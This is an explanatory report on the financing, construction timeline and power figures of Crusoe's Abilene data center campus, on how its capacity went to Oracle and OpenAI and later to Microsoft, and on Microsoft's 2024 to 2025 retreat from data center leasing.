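# Microsoft, OpenAI and the expansion of Crusoe's Abilene data center campus

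## The Abilene campus and its chain of tenants

Crusoe, a developer, is building one of the largest data center campuses in the United States in Abilene, West Texas. Each building has about half a million square feet and holds specialized chips that train and run artificial intelligence models. Oracle, a software company that also rents out computing power, leases the first eight buildings and runs them for OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. Crusoe is building two more next door for Microsoft, which has backed OpenAI since 2019 and was for years its main supplier of computing power.

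Oracle took the first two buildings for OpenAI in mid-2024 and the other six in early 2025. In September 2025, Oracle and OpenAI announced that they might add 600 megawatts nearby. They later dropped that plan, and Microsoft leased the capacity in March 2026.

### Who does what, and who pays

Lancium, an energy company based near Houston, is at the bottom of the chain and provides the land and its grid connection. It named the site the Lancium Clean Campus. When Crusoe (2025) announced its second round of building in March 2025, it said Lancium acquires land, engineers sites and connects them to the grid, in this case with a 1.2-gigawatt link. Crusoe gave no price for the land, engineering or grid connection.

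Crusoe designs and constructs the buildings and owns them jointly with Blue Owl Capital, an asset manager, and Primary Digital Infrastructure, an investment firm. Their joint venture, whose size Crusoe (2025) put at $15 billion in May 2025, leases the buildings to Oracle.

Oracle has a 15-year lease on the whole campus. It buys and installs the chips and operates them as part of its cloud business. According to a May 2025 Financial Times report quoted in Siegler's *The Stargate Data Center Layer Cake*, Oracle planned to spend about $40 billion on some 400,000 Nvidia chips for the site and lease their computing power to OpenAI. OpenAI owns neither the buildings nor the chips. DatacenterDynamics' *Crusoe begins construction on second phase of Abilene, Texas data center campus* describes an earlier arrangement in which Oracle would have leased the capacity to Microsoft, which would have supplied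 OpenAI.

The best public estimates of the payments between these companies are in *How Oracle Is Winning the AI Compute Market* (Ontiveros, Patel and Nishball, 2025), from the research firm SemiAnalysis. It estimates that OpenAI pays Oracle close to $10 billion a year on five-year contracts, and that Oracle pays its landlord more than $1 billion a year for fifteen years, or $15 billion to $20 billion in all. The landlord repays its lenders, chiefly JPMorgan Chase. Electricity seems to be charged separately, since the law firm Husch Blackwell advised Crusoe on how to structure the sale of power to the data center's tenants.

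The two contracts differ in length, and most of the risk comes from that difference. If OpenAI left at the end of its five years, Oracle would still owe about ten years of rent, more than $10 billion, and would own several hundred thousand aging chips. If OpenAI ran out of money sooner, the bill would be larger. This was a real possibility when Oracle signed, since OpenAI was then taking in about $2 billion a year and spending far more. Crusoe was also a risk, because it had started in cryptocurrency mining and had never completed a project of this size.

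Ontiveros and colleagues explain Oracle's acceptance of these terms by the finances of data center developers. Developers generally need seven to nine years to earn back the cost of a data center, but customers who rent AI chips usually sign for two or three years, and five at most. No developer can easily borrow billions against a contract that ends before the building has paid for itself. Oracle had a good credit rating and was willing to sign for fifteen years, which made the project financeable and gave Oracle a very large customer that it would otherwise have struggled to win. If Oracle stopped paying, the first losses would come out of the roughly $5 billion in cash that Crusoe and Blue Owl put in, and the banks would bear the rest.

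So far the bet looks sound. On a September 2026 earnings call, Oracle's co-chief executive Clay Magouyrk said that customers had renewed or re-bought expiring chip capacity at prices 20 percent above the old contracts (Kovar, 2026, *Oracle Turns Up The AI Heat With Cloud Infrastructure Boom, Agentic Apps*). But that figure covers Oracle's whole fleet in a single quarter of very strong demand, so it is weak evidence of what the Abilene chips will fetch in 2031.

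### Stargate

OpenAI, Oracle, the Japanese investment group SoftBank and the Abu Dhabi investment firm MGX announced Stargate at the White House in January 2025, as a joint venture that would invest $500 billion in American data centers. The partners presented Abilene as their first site, although Crusoe had already been building there for seven months with Oracle as its tenant.

The Financial Times report that Siegler quotes found that the Stargate joint venture had not invested in the Abilene site. A month later, Ontiveros and colleagues wrote that, as far as they knew, the venture had done nothing meaningful. By September 2025, OpenAI (2025) was using the name Stargate more broadly, for its "overarching AI infrastructure platform". This included the Oracle sites, two sites with SoftBank and continuing projects with CoreWeave, another cloud company, which together came to nearly 7 gigawatts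 of planned capacity.

The Stargate name therefore indicates who will use a site's computing, but not who signed the contract for it. At Abilene, "Stargate took the capacity" means in practice that Oracle leased it and OpenAI agreed to use it.

### Site power and IT power

The industry measures the size of a data center by its electric power, in megawatts (MW) or gigawatts (GW), where 1 GW is 1,000 MW. It uses two figures for the same building: site power, which covers everything the building needs, and IT power, which covers only what reaches the computers and excludes cooling and electrical losses.

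The first eight Abilene buildings have 1,200 MW of site power, or 150 MW each. Each building has 103 MW of IT power, according to *OpenAI Stargate Abilene*, the research group Epoch AI's page tracking the campus. The other 47 MW go to cooling, losses and spare capacity. IT power across the eight buildings totals 824 MW, so "1.2 gigawatts" and "824 megawatts" describe the same campus, measured by site power and IT power respectively.

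Announcements often don't specify whether a figure is IT power or site power, and sometimes mix the two. The usual figure for the first two buildings, 206 MW, matches their IT power, while the 1.2 GW for all eight is site power. Subtracting 206 MW from 1.2 GW therefore greatly overstates the power of the last six buildings.

### The two phases

Crusoe planned all eight buildings from early on. In October 2024, Norton Rose Fulbright (2024), a law firm representing Crusoe, already described the first two as the opening phase of a 1.2 GW project.

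Work on the first two buildings began in June 2024. The owners formed a $3.4 billion joint venture for them that October, and JPMorgan lent $2.3 billion in January 2025 (Coen, *JP Morgan Chase Supplies $2.3B for Texas Data Center Project*, 2025). Oracle had leased all of the space. Work on the second phase, of six buildings, began in March 2025, and a group of banks led by JPMorgan lent $7.1 billion for it (Commercial Observer, *JP Morgan Chase Lends $7B on Oracle-Leased Texas Data Center Development*, 2025). The two loans and the owners' cash add up to roughly the $15 billion that Crusoe gave as the size of the venture. With the second loan, all eight buildings were fully funded (Gardizy, *JPMorgan to Lend More Than $7 Billion For OpenAI Data Center*). This funding excludes the chips, which Oracle pays for.

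Most of the electricity comes from the Texas grid, through two substations of about 200 MW and 1 GW. The site also has a gas plant. Lockwood's web page on Stargate cites a January 2025 permit application for 360.5 MW of gas generation with no grid connection. That is about 30 percent of the campus's site power, enough for two buildings and part of a third. According to an Oracle fact sheet (2025), the plant will "ultimately" provide backup power in place of diesel generators. The turbines may have supplied more than backup power in the meantime, because the larger substation still looked unfinished in satellite images from January 2026.

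Crusoe has made much of its speed, and RCR Wireless' *Crusoe brings Abilene AIDC online with Oracle partnership* repeated the claim that both first-phase buildings went live within a year of groundbreaking. Oracle did deliver the first racks of chips within that year, in June 2025, but on September 23, 2025, it listed one building as running and seven as under construction. The second phase has also slipped. Crusoe first promised it for mid-2026, but by March 2026 was promising it for the end of the year.

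Epoch AI has pieced together when each building came into use, from satellite images, regulatory filings and company statements.

| Buildings | In use from about | Total IT power | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | September 2025 | 103 MW | Satellite image, Crusoe's announcement |
| 2 | December 2025 | 206 MW | Regulatory filing, satellite images |
| 3 and 4 | May 2026 | 412 MW | Estimate from outside appearance and an Oracle post |
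| 5 and 6 | September 2026 | 618 MW | Oracle's earnings call |
| 7 and 8 | November 2026 | 824 MW | Estimate from the pace of earlier buildings |

The last row has the weakest evidence. Epoch AI reasoned that Building 8 looked in March 2026 much as Building 3 had looked the previous September, and that Building 3 was running about seven months later. Oracle has not confirmed this estimate. On September 10, 2026, it said that it had delivered six of the eight buildings, or 75 percent of the capacity. Oracle's *AI Data Centers*, a web page with news up to late October, still gave 75 percent, with the rest to follow in later quarters. In its latest statement, on November 20, Oracle called the campus "nearly complete" and said that OpenAI's Astra-6 model had been trained there. Six buildings are therefore certainly in use, and the last two are either just starting up or close to it.

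### Two different expansions

Companies and reporters have used the word "expansion" for two separate pieces of this campus.

The earlier expansion is the second phase, which consists of six buildings. Crusoe announced them in March 2025 under a headline about expanding the campus to 1.2 gigawatts, and Ontiveros and colleagues also use "expansion" to refer to Oracle's lease on them. Oracle leased this capacity for OpenAI and has kept it.

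The expansion first appeared in September 2025, when OpenAI mentioned a "potential expansion of 600 megawatts" near the existing campus. Fortune's *OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank expand Stargate with five new AI data centers* (2025) placed it "on another site", and Oracle's fact sheet of the same day listed it separately from the eight buildings. Oracle and OpenAI gave up this capacity, and Microsoft leased it. Epoch AI's *Crusoe Abilene Expansion* traces the capacity from the Oracle and OpenAI plan to Microsoft's.

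Crusoe (2026) described Microsoft's part in March 2026 as two buildings with 336 MW of IT power each, on a campus next to the older one and with its own 900 MW power plant. Crusoe expects to switch on the first building in mid-2027. Epoch AI expects one building to be operating in September 2027 and the other in November, based on completion dates in regulatory filings. In news reports, 672 MW refers to the combined IT power of these two buildings and 900 MW to the capacity of their power plant. The 900 MW and the older campus's 1.2 GW add up to the 2.1 GW that Crusoe now advertises for Abilene as a whole.

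Crusoe called this an expansion too, so the two need separate names. In this report, "the second phase" means the six buildings of 2025, and "the expansion" means only the capacity that went to Microsoft.

In early 2025, Crusoe announced that it was expanding the Abilene campus for Stargate, while Microsoft was cutting back on data center leases. The second phase was part of a plan from 2024, and Oracle had probably signed for it by January 2025, so the timing does not mean that Microsoft turned down an Abilene expansion and OpenAI's partners picked it up. The expansion changed hands a year later, from Oracle and OpenAI to Microsoft.

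## How the first Abilene buildings went to Oracle and OpenAI

Before 2025, Microsoft had the exclusive right to supply OpenAI's computing, and the first Abilene deal had to accommodate that right.

### Microsoft's exclusive right

The right dates from July 2019, when Microsoft agreed to invest $1 billion in OpenAI in exchange for exclusive cloud rights and a license to its technology. The technology news site GeekWire pieced together this history from court filings in Elon Musk's lawsuit against the two companies. Microsoft invested another $10 billion in January 2023 and remained OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider. By late 2024, most of OpenAI's computing power was in Microsoft buildings near Phoenix, according to Bisnow's *OpenAI Says Microsoft Can't Keep Up With Its Data Center Plans*.

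The arrangement gave OpenAI a supplier that would spend billions on it before the company had much revenue, but OpenAI could grow only as fast as Microsoft built computing capacity. Around the end of January 2023, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, that ChatGPT had 6 million daily users, the most it could handle, and had turned away 50 million people who tried to sign up. Microsoft was short of computing too. Nadella testified in 2026 that backing OpenAI had meant taking machines from Microsoft's own AI teams, GeekWire reported from the trial.

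In the fall of 2023, Altman asked Nadella for billions of dollars more. Nadella seemed open to the idea but had second thoughts after OpenAI's board briefly fired Altman in November. Microsoft then resisted OpenAI's repeated requests for money and computing, which led OpenAI to look for other suppliers. This account comes from the New York Times, which spoke to 19 people, and The Decoder's *Microsoft reconsidered OpenAI investment strategy after Altman's brief ouster* summarizes it.

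### The June 2024 deal

Before OpenAI became interested in Abilene, Oracle and Crusoe discussed designing the site for Musk's xAI, under the code name Project Ludicrous. Those plans ended when Musk decided to build his own data center in Memphis, Tennessee. Altman then moved quickly to take xAI's place, three people who worked on the deal told The Information, a technology news site, in a passage quoted in Siegler's *From 'Space Balls' to 'Stargate'*. *Inside the First Stargate AI Data Center* (Ghaffary, Ford and Chang, 2025) also reports that Oracle was talking with Musk before Altman came in. Neither account mentions Microsoft considering the site for itself.

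On June 11, 2024, Oracle, Microsoft and OpenAI announced a partnership. Oracle (2024) described it as extending the AI platform of Azure, Microsoft's cloud business, onto Oracle's cloud to give OpenAI more capacity. The announcement did not mention Abilene, a price or an amount of power. Later, Bisnow reported that the deal was for hundreds of megawatts in Abilene, and the New York Times put the price at $10 billion.

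Microsoft would rent servers from Oracle and provide them to OpenAI, which would use Azure's software on them. OpenAI was therefore still formally buying all its computing from Microsoft, and the deal added to Azure's revenue, but OpenAI negotiated directly with Oracle. Data Center Dynamics, summarizing The Information's reporting, wrote that Microsoft was "not deeply involved in the project".

Reports differ on why the exclusivity clause did not prevent the deal. In a passage from The Information quoted in Siegler's *OpenAI's Space Race*, a person who knew the contract said it already contained a provision allowing OpenAI to make such deals. The New York Times instead reported that Microsoft agreed to let OpenAI sign with Oracle. Both could be true if the provision required Microsoft's agreement, but the companies have not published the contract. Either way, Microsoft put its name to the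 announcement and did not block the deal.

Oracle's deal with Microsoft was already public in June 2024, so some retellings have the dates slightly wrong. Siegler, for example, wrote that Oracle signed with Microsoft after xAI pulled out in July. In July, Oracle and xAI ended a wider negotiation over a reported $10 billion of servers. According to TechRadar's *Oracle and Musk-owned xAI close talks on reported $10bn server deal*, a source close to Oracle told Reuters that Oracle had already given the capacity to another customer by then.

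### OpenAI's complaint in October 2024

OpenAI raised $6.6 billion in early October 2024. Altman and the chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, then told employees that the company would do more to find its own data centers and chips. Friar had already told some shareholders that Microsoft was not moving fast enough.

The Information, which broke this story, also reported that OpenAI was negotiating to rent the whole Abilene site. OpenAI succeeded a few months later, when Oracle leased the remaining six buildings for it. The site was due to reach just under 1 GW by mid-2026, and might reach 2 GW if Oracle could find the power. By Epoch AI's dates, however, only four buildings were in use in mid-2026, with about 600 MW of site power.

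Altman was still seeking capacity from Microsoft, which planned to give OpenAI about 300,000 of Nvidia's new GB200 chips by the end of 2025, at sites in Wisconsin and Atlanta. He asked Microsoft to speed up the Wisconsin site, part of which could open in the second half of 2025, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly turns to Oracle*. The main worry was xAI, which had just built one of the world's largest AI clusters in Memphis, in 122 days by its own account.

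Microsoft was building faster than it ever had, but OpenAI wanted more. Bisnow attributed Microsoft's caution partly to a fear that investors would punish it for spending that brought no near-term revenue. OpenAI was much less constrained by such worries and had recently pitched White House officials on several 5 GW data centers, each about four times the size of the Abilene campus.

These outlets all relied on the same report in The Information, so their agreement adds little evidence. The complaint itself came from OpenAI executives, who had just raised money and needed to explain to investors why they wanted new suppliers. But the shortage seems to have been real. In January 2025, The Information reported that as 2024 ended, Altman still wasn't getting enough servers from Microsoft to stay ahead of competitors.

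### Wisconsin and Abilene compared

The best test of the complaint is whether Microsoft's own site was late. SemiAnalysis compared the two projects in *Microsoft's AI Strategy Deconstructed* (Ontiveros, Patel and Xie, November 2025). The dates and sizes below are the firm's estimates.

| | Microsoft in Wisconsin | Oracle in Abilene |
|---|---|---|
| Start of construction | More than two years earlier, so by late 2023 | May 2024 |
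| First computing | Not yet running in November 2025 | September 2025 |
| Large-scale capacity | Full 1.5 GW expansion in mid-2027 at the earliest | More than 1 GW in mid-2026 |

Microsoft had started at least six months earlier but was still behind. SemiAnalysis believes Microsoft had planned an even larger project in Wisconsin, the $100 billion supercomputer that OpenAI was already calling Stargate in early 2024. The campus would eventually have had more than 2 GW of IT power. The firm considers Microsoft's slow construction a key reason the work went to Oracle and Abilene instead. It also says Microsoft planned the Wisconsin expansion badly, because the power lines would not be ready for the full load until mid-2027.

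The comparison is somewhat unfair to Microsoft because Oracle could open its first building after finishing about a third as much capacity. Microsoft's first Wisconsin building for AI chips was to draw about 300 MW and hold more than 150,000 GB200s, while each Abilene building has 103 MW of IT power. According to Epoch AI, Abilene did not pass 300 MW of IT power until about May 2026.

Abilene's lead at large scale has also shrunk. The campus needs seven buildings to pass 1 GW of site power, and Epoch AI dates the seventh to about November 2026. That would put Abilene seven or eight months ahead of the mid-2027 date for Wisconsin, down from a year.

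Wisconsin was also not necessarily late by its original target. When the $100 billion plan first came out, The Information expected the smaller Wisconsin data center to launch "as soon as 2026". In November 2025, a site that was not yet running could still meet that date, and there were a few weeks left for the partial opening in late 2025 that had seemed possible in October 2024. Microsoft was also adding capacity elsewhere. SemiAnalysis estimates that Microsoft's Arizona buildings held about 130,000 chips for OpenAI, and the developer QTS had built Microsoft a 300 MW sister site in Georgia.

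OpenAI had good reason to think Oracle could get it more computing power sooner. The evidence that Microsoft broke a promise is much weaker.

### How the contract changed

Microsoft and OpenAI have rewritten their contract several times since the first Abilene deal. The changes concerned two kinds of exclusivity: whose computers OpenAI could use, and whose cloud could offer OpenAI's models to customers, chiefly through the API, which lets other companies build the models into their own software.

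| Date | Supply of computing to OpenAI | Sale of OpenAI's products |
|---|---|---|
| June 2024 | Microsoft only, with Oracle's servers rented through it | API on Azure only |
| January 2025 | Microsoft has first claim on new capacity | API on Azure only |
| October 2025 | Microsoft has no first claim; OpenAI commits to $250 billion more of Azure | API on Azure only; other products on any cloud |
| April 2026 | Microsoft is "primary cloud partner" | All products on any cloud, but first on Azure |

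In January 2025, on the day Stargate launched, Microsoft announced that it had given up its exclusive right to provide OpenAI's new computing capacity but kept a right of first refusal. OpenAI had to offer Microsoft the business before taking it to another provider. Microsoft did not publish details such as how long it had to respond or whether it had to match a competitor's price. OpenAI also made a large new commitment to buy from Azure.

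Microsoft also said in the same statement that it had given OpenAI permission to add computing capacity, mainly for research and training models. This concession matters more for Abilene than the first. Microsoft did not name any sites, but Abilene was intended for training models, and the Stargate announcement listed Microsoft as a technology partner. GeekWire noted at the time that the change cleared the way for OpenAI to work with Oracle on Stargate. Oracle could now supply OpenAI directly, and Microsoft no longer had to be the formal customer.

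Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal after nine months, in October 2025, as part of a wider settlement that let OpenAI reorganize as a more conventional for-profit company (Microsoft, 2025). OpenAI contracted to buy an additional $250 billion of Azure services, and Microsoft held a stake of about 27 percent in the reorganized company. OpenAI published the same terms. Neither company said over how many years OpenAI would spend the money, so the commitment is hard to compare with other contracts. Six days after the settlement, OpenAI signed a seven-year, $38 billion deal with Amazon's cloud business.

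In one sense Microsoft did well out of this, because it got a very large order in exchange for a claim on future business that it had often not wanted to use. But by then Oracle had become OpenAI's main supplier of AI chips. SemiAnalysis counted more than $420 billion in contracts between the two companies over the preceding year.

The April 2026 amendment was mostly about sales. Microsoft remained OpenAI's "primary cloud partner", and OpenAI's products would still launch first on Azure unless Microsoft could not and chose not to support them (Microsoft, 2026). But OpenAI could now sell all its products through any cloud, and Microsoft's license to OpenAI's technology became non-exclusive. OpenAI again published matching terms. Neither statement defines "primary" as a specific share of OpenAI's computing.

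OpenAI's complaint behind this amendment also differed from its complaint in 2024. By 2026 it had plenty of suppliers and wanted more places to sell its products. Shortly before the amendment, OpenAI's revenue chief, Denise Dresser, wrote in an internal memo that the Microsoft partnership had limited the company's ability to reach business customers, many of whom preferred Amazon's platform. Axios' *OpenAI rips Anthropic, distances itself from Microsoft* published parts of the memo.

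### Whether Microsoft passed on Abilene

When people say that Microsoft "passed on" Abilene, as they sometimes do, they could mean that it refused a lease it was offered, that it allowed OpenAI to use another supplier, or that it lost the business because it didn't build fast enough. The evidence is stronger for some of these claims than for others.

There is very little evidence that Microsoft refused a lease. No 2025 report of a refusal has turned up, from Bloomberg or anyone else. A long Bloomberg Businessweek article by Ghaffary and colleagues, from May 2025, covers Musk's early interest in the site, the new contract between Microsoft and OpenAI, and Microsoft's retreat from some other data center plans, but it does not connect that retreat to Abilene. A refusal would also contradict the record for the first two buildings, because Microsoft was formally the customer. Siegler's *Microsoft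 Steals a Stargate* even says that Microsoft stepped in when Musk left, though on OpenAI's behalf.

Microsoft did turn down OpenAI business on other occasions, which may be where the idea comes from. In 2017, before Microsoft had any exclusive right, its cloud executives rejected OpenAI's request for computing to train a video game-playing AI because the deal would lose too much money, and OpenAI went to Google. In March 2025, Semafor's *Microsoft chose not to exercise $12 billion Coreweave option* (2025) reported that Microsoft had declined an option to buy more capacity from CoreWeave and that OpenAI had taken the contract. People attribute the same sequence to Abilene, where Crusoe was announcing the second phase in the same months, but the CoreWeave contract involved a different company and different data centers.

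While Microsoft held its right of first refusal, OpenAI may have had to offer it new capacity that the public never heard about. OpenAI probably did not have to offer the second phase, since Oracle seems to have signed for it by January 2025 and Microsoft had approved additional capacity for training. OpenAI and Oracle first mentioned the expansion in September 2025, five weeks before Microsoft gave up the right, so Microsoft could in principle have had a chance to claim it. But the expansion was only a possibility at that point, and nobody has reported that OpenAI offered it to Microsoft.

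The refusal on record came from OpenAI, which turned down the expansion in March 2026, as Bloomberg's *Oracle and OpenAI End Plans to Expand Flagship Data Center* (2026) and Fortune (2026) reported.

Microsoft's consent to a competing supplier is well established and does not depend on anonymous sources. Microsoft joined the June 2024 announcement, acted as the formal customer, and published its approval of further building in January 2025. The claim that Microsoft was too slow is also fairly well supported, although it rests more on OpenAI's complaints and SemiAnalysis's estimates.

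It is less clear how much of the slowness was deliberate. Ontiveros and colleagues think that Microsoft lost the work partly through poor execution and partly by choice, because it did not want OpenAI to account for close to half of Azure's revenue. Nadella gave a similar reason in a November 2025 interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast. Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis suggested that Microsoft had turned Oracle into a major competitor by refusing this business and giving away its right of first refusal. Nadella did not dispute that Microsoft had turned business down, and replied that it made no sense to be "a hoster for one model company".

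This is good evidence that Microsoft did not want all of OpenAI's business. But Nadella did not mention Abilene in that answer, and he was speaking more than a year after the first Abilene deal, when it was more comfortable to describe the loss as a strategy than as the result of a delay. Most likely, Microsoft was unwilling to build everything OpenAI wanted, built some of it more slowly than OpenAI wanted, and let Oracle supply the rest.

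## Microsoft's cutback in data center leasing, 2024 to 2025

While Crusoe was building at Abilene, Microsoft was giving up data center capacity in several countries. It had been by far the biggest tenant in the market, but in mid-2024 it almost stopped signing new leases. Most investors learned of this in February 2025, when the brokerage TD Cowen published the first of several notes about it.

### What Microsoft dropped

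A cloud company usually goes through several stages before it leases a data center. It may start with a letter of intent to lease the space, which it can normally drop without breaking a contract. A later document, the statement of qualification, sets the terms of the lease but is not itself a lease. TD Cowen found that close to 100 percent of these statements lead to a lease and that landlords take them as the signal to start building, according to GIXtools' *Questions arise about reasons why Microsoft has cancelled data center lease plans*.

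On February 21, TD Cowen wrote that Microsoft was pulling back at every stage of securing data center capacity. The firm said Microsoft had canceled US leases for "a couple of hundred megawatts" (Vlastelica and Purnell, 2025, *Microsoft cancels leases for AI data centers, analyst says*) and was turning fewer statements of qualification into leases. Microsoft had also let letters of intent for more than 1 GW expire, walked away from several negotiations over sites of more than 100 MW each, and given up at least five parcels of land (Bisnow, *Microsoft Scraps Data Center Leases Amid Possible Oversupply*).

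In a second note, on February 24, the same analysts linked the cutback to OpenAI's shift toward Oracle and other partners. Vlastelica and Purnell reported that the analysts thought the shift left overall demand for leased data centers about the same.

Another note followed on March 26, quoted in Heatmap's *Why Are AI Stocks Falling Again?* (2025). It reported that over six months Microsoft had walked away from more than 2 GW of capacity in the United States and Europe that was "in process to be leased". Microsoft had also deferred or canceled some existing leases on both continents in the previous month.

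TD Cowen gathered this through "channel checks", which are inquiries among the companies that supply and build data centers. Some of the February findings came from a telecommunications industry conference, according to a passage from the note quoted in Zitron's *Power Cut*. The method is fairly good at detecting a cutback, because landlords know which deals they have lost, but it reveals much less about the reasons for one. In February the analysts acknowledged that they had learned less than they wanted about Microsoft's reasons and could not tell whether the stalled statements of qualification were delayed or abandoned.

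### Microsoft's reply

Microsoft declined to comment on the February note but repeated that it would spend more than $80 billion on infrastructure in the fiscal year ending in June 2025. It added that it might "strategically pace or adjust our infrastructure in some areas". Data Center Dynamics (2025) noted that Microsoft gave the press the same statement, word for word, in March.

Neither statement denied the cancellations. The $80 billion was consistent with them because it covered a single year and much of it went on chips and buildings already under way, while most of the dropped space would not have opened until 2027 or later. Spending fell by about 5 percent to $21.4 billion in the first three months of 2025, which CIO Dive (2025) identified as the first quarterly decline since early in Microsoft's 2023 fiscal year. Amy Hood, the company's chief financial officer, attributed the decline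 to the timing of lease deliveries.

Some analysts thought TD Cowen had overstated the importance of the cutback. Jordan Klein of Mizuho Securities called the February news "business as usual" for a company of Microsoft's size and pointed out that Microsoft had never signed many of the leases.

Microsoft confirmed part of the reported cutback in April 2025, when Noelle Walsh, who runs its cloud operations, wrote that it was "slowing or pausing some early-stage projects". *Microsoft is shelving plans for a $1 billion Ohio AI data center* (O'Brien, 2025) reported that these included a $1 billion plan for three sites in Ohio, two of which Microsoft would keep as farmland. Bloomberg's *Microsoft Pulls Back on Data Centers From Chicago to Jakarta* (2025) listed halted talks or delayed sites in Indonesia, the UK, Australia, Illinois, North Dakota and Wisconsin.

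### Why the figures do not add up to one total

SemiAnalysis had told its clients about the cutback in December 2024, two months before TD Cowen's note. In April 2025 it published a correction to the coverage, *Microsoft's Datacenter Freeze* (Patel, Eliahou Ontiveros and Barkin, 2025). The article pointed out that the 2 GW consisted of non-binding letters of intent and that Microsoft still had about 5 GW of pre-leased capacity, meaning space under a binding lease that was not yet ready for use. TD Cowen had distinguished the 2 GW from existing leases, so the mistake was mostly made in coverage of its note.

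However, Patel and colleagues believed that Microsoft had dropped significantly more than 2 GW of non-binding agreements. They also found that it had frozen 1.5 GW of data centers that it was building for itself and that were due to open in 2025 and 2026. This freeze mattered more in the short term than the leases did. At several sites, Microsoft slowly continued groundwork but stopped work on the buildings and delayed or canceled orders for cooling and electrical equipment.

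| Amount | What it measures | Source |
|---|---|---|
| About 200 MW | Signed US leases that Microsoft canceled | TD Cowen, February 2025 |
| More than 1 GW | Letters of intent that Microsoft let expire | TD Cowen, February 2025 |
| More than 2 GW | Space Microsoft was negotiating to lease and dropped within six months | TD Cowen, March 2025 |
| About 5 GW | Space Microsoft kept under binding leases, opening from 2025 to 2028 | Patel and colleagues |
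| 1.5 GW | Microsoft's own projects, frozen | Patel and colleagues |
| More than 3.5 GW | Capacity that Microsoft would otherwise have had by 2028 | Ontiveros and colleagues |

Microsoft kept the 5 GW of capacity, so it doesn't belong in a total of cuts. The 1 GW of expired letters probably overlaps with the 2 GW in the next row, because the February and March notes cover some of the same months. The 3.5 GW seems to be the drop in SemiAnalysis's forecast of Microsoft's capacity by 2028, from 12–13 GW before the pause to about 9.5 GW after it. That drop would already include much of the frozen construction.

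Zitron, a critic of the AI industry, added up canceled leases, expired letters and abandoned land, and concluded that Microsoft had given up expansion equal to more than 14 percent of its current capacity. Such figures can mislead. Microsoft had only considered leasing most of that space, but he compared it with data centers already running.

### Why Microsoft cut back

TD Cowen first suspected that Microsoft had more capacity on the way than it needed. Microsoft itself repeatedly reported a shortage. On its earnings call of April 30, 2025, Hood said that demand was growing a bit faster than new capacity and that AI computing would remain tight beyond June. Both could be true because data centers take years to plan and build, so Microsoft could be short of space in 2025 and still expect to have too much in 2028.

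The excess probably came from OpenAI's plans. In the March note, quoted in Computer Weekly's *Microsoft’s ‘fraying relationship’ with OpenAI blamed for datacentre expansion plan rollback* (2025), TD Cowen attributed the cutback largely to a "decision to not support incremental OpenAI training workloads". By SemiAnalysis's estimate, Microsoft had accounted for more than 60 percent of newly leased space from early 2023 to mid-2024, and it had leased that space mainly for OpenAI. Its leasing stopped at about the time OpenAI's first Abilene deal became public. If OpenAI was going to train its next models on Oracle's machines, Microsoft no longer needed all the space it had been reserving.

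The timing also rules out DeepSeek as the cause, though many investors connected it with the February news. Microsoft had stopped leasing months before the Chinese company's cheap, capable model shook technology stocks in January 2025. SemiAnalysis also blamed weak demand for Microsoft's own AI products, according to The Decoder's *Microsoft downshifts on data centers*. This may have contributed, but it doesn't fit well with the shortage Hood described.

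The delays in Wisconsin suggest that slow construction helps explain why OpenAI turned to Oracle. Slow construction does not explain why Microsoft gave up space that other companies were going to build for it, or why it froze projects it was building itself. Patel and colleagues report that those projects already had power and permits, and they consider the slowdown deliberate.

Landlords' delays played a part in the canceled leases. TD Cowen found that Microsoft had cited late delivery of power and buildings as grounds for canceling, and Broadband Breakfast's *Microsoft Scraps Multiple Data Center Leases* (2025) reported that Meta had used the same tactic in an earlier cutback. A later TD Cowen note, summarized by TipRanks, again tied the cancellations to delays, but also found that Microsoft was looking for more space where it already had data centers. The delays were probably more a way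 to get out of the leases than the reason Microsoft wanted to leave. The freeze on new leasing may also have been less complete than SemiAnalysis believed.

### Nadella's defense

Nadella explained the pause in November 2025, in Dwarkesh Patel's interview *Satya Nadella*. He said he did not want to depend on one customer, and that he wanted a "fungible" fleet of data centers that could switch between training models, running them and other cloud work. He expected much of Azure's profit to come from the databases and storage that customers use alongside AI chips, and he did not want a few very large chip rentals to crowd out that business. He also expected that any AI company that grew large enough would eventually run its own data centers.

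Nadella also had a technical reason. Each new generation of Nvidia chips needs more power per rack and different cooling, so a building designed for one generation may suit the next badly. If Microsoft built several gigawatts at once, it would be stuck with one generation for four or five years. He preferred to add capacity steadily and spread it across more countries, partly because European rules can prevent a company from sending customers' data to Texas for processing.

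Nadella had made these arguments before the interview, on the April earnings call. He warned against having "one big data center in one region" when demand was global, and said that the kind of computing customers wanted was changing.

Nadella's point about location is his weakest, because Microsoft was cutting back in some of the regions where he said it needed to build. Ontiveros and colleagues list the UK, the Nordic countries, Australia, Japan, India and Latin America among the places where Microsoft dropped plans, and TD Cowen found in February that the company was moving international spending to the United States. Dylan Patel also asked why Microsoft hadn't built the capacity anyway and used it for its own products. Nadella replied that he might want it in a different place or at a different time, which is reasonable for some sites but doesn't explain a retreat on this scale.

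The argument about chip generations is better, because a poorly timed building can lose value quickly. Nadella's wish to avoid depending on OpenAI fits both the timing of the cutback and the contracts Microsoft gave up.

### How much profit Microsoft gave up

Ontiveros and colleagues at SemiAnalysis estimated what this choice cost Microsoft. They estimated that Oracle's contracts with OpenAI would bring in about $150 billion in gross profit, or $30 billion a year for five years. Microsoft's gross profit in its 2025 fiscal year was $194 billion, and they wrote that the OpenAI business would have increased it by "over 18%".

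The correct figure is about 15 percent, because 30 divided by 194 is 0.155. The 18 percent figure may come from subtracting the $30 billion from the $194 billion before dividing, which would make sense only if Microsoft's profit had already included the OpenAI contracts.

Even 15 percent is a high estimate of the loss. It assumes that Microsoft would have won every contract Oracle did, on the same terms, and that OpenAI will pay in full. It also compares profits that would come mostly in later years with Microsoft's 2025 profit, although Microsoft's annual profit is likely to grow by then.

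The business would also have required a lot of capital. SemiAnalysis estimated that Oracle earns a return of about 20 percent on its investment in AI computing, compared with 35 to 40 percent for Microsoft as a whole. That supports Nadella's view that this business was worse than Microsoft's existing one. But when SemiAnalysis excluded the share of revenue that OpenAI pays to Microsoft, the return on Microsoft's own AI computing was not much higher than Oracle's, so the business Microsoft turned down was poor compared with its software but fairly normal for AI data centers.

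### Who took the dropped capacity

Other large technology companies quickly took much of the space. In March 2025, TD Cowen reported that Google was taking over capacity Microsoft had abandoned abroad and that Meta was doing the same in the United States (Babu and Lamba, 2025, *Microsoft pulls back from more data center leases in US and Europe*). SemiAnalysis later listed Oracle, Amazon and CoreWeave among the companies taking the space.

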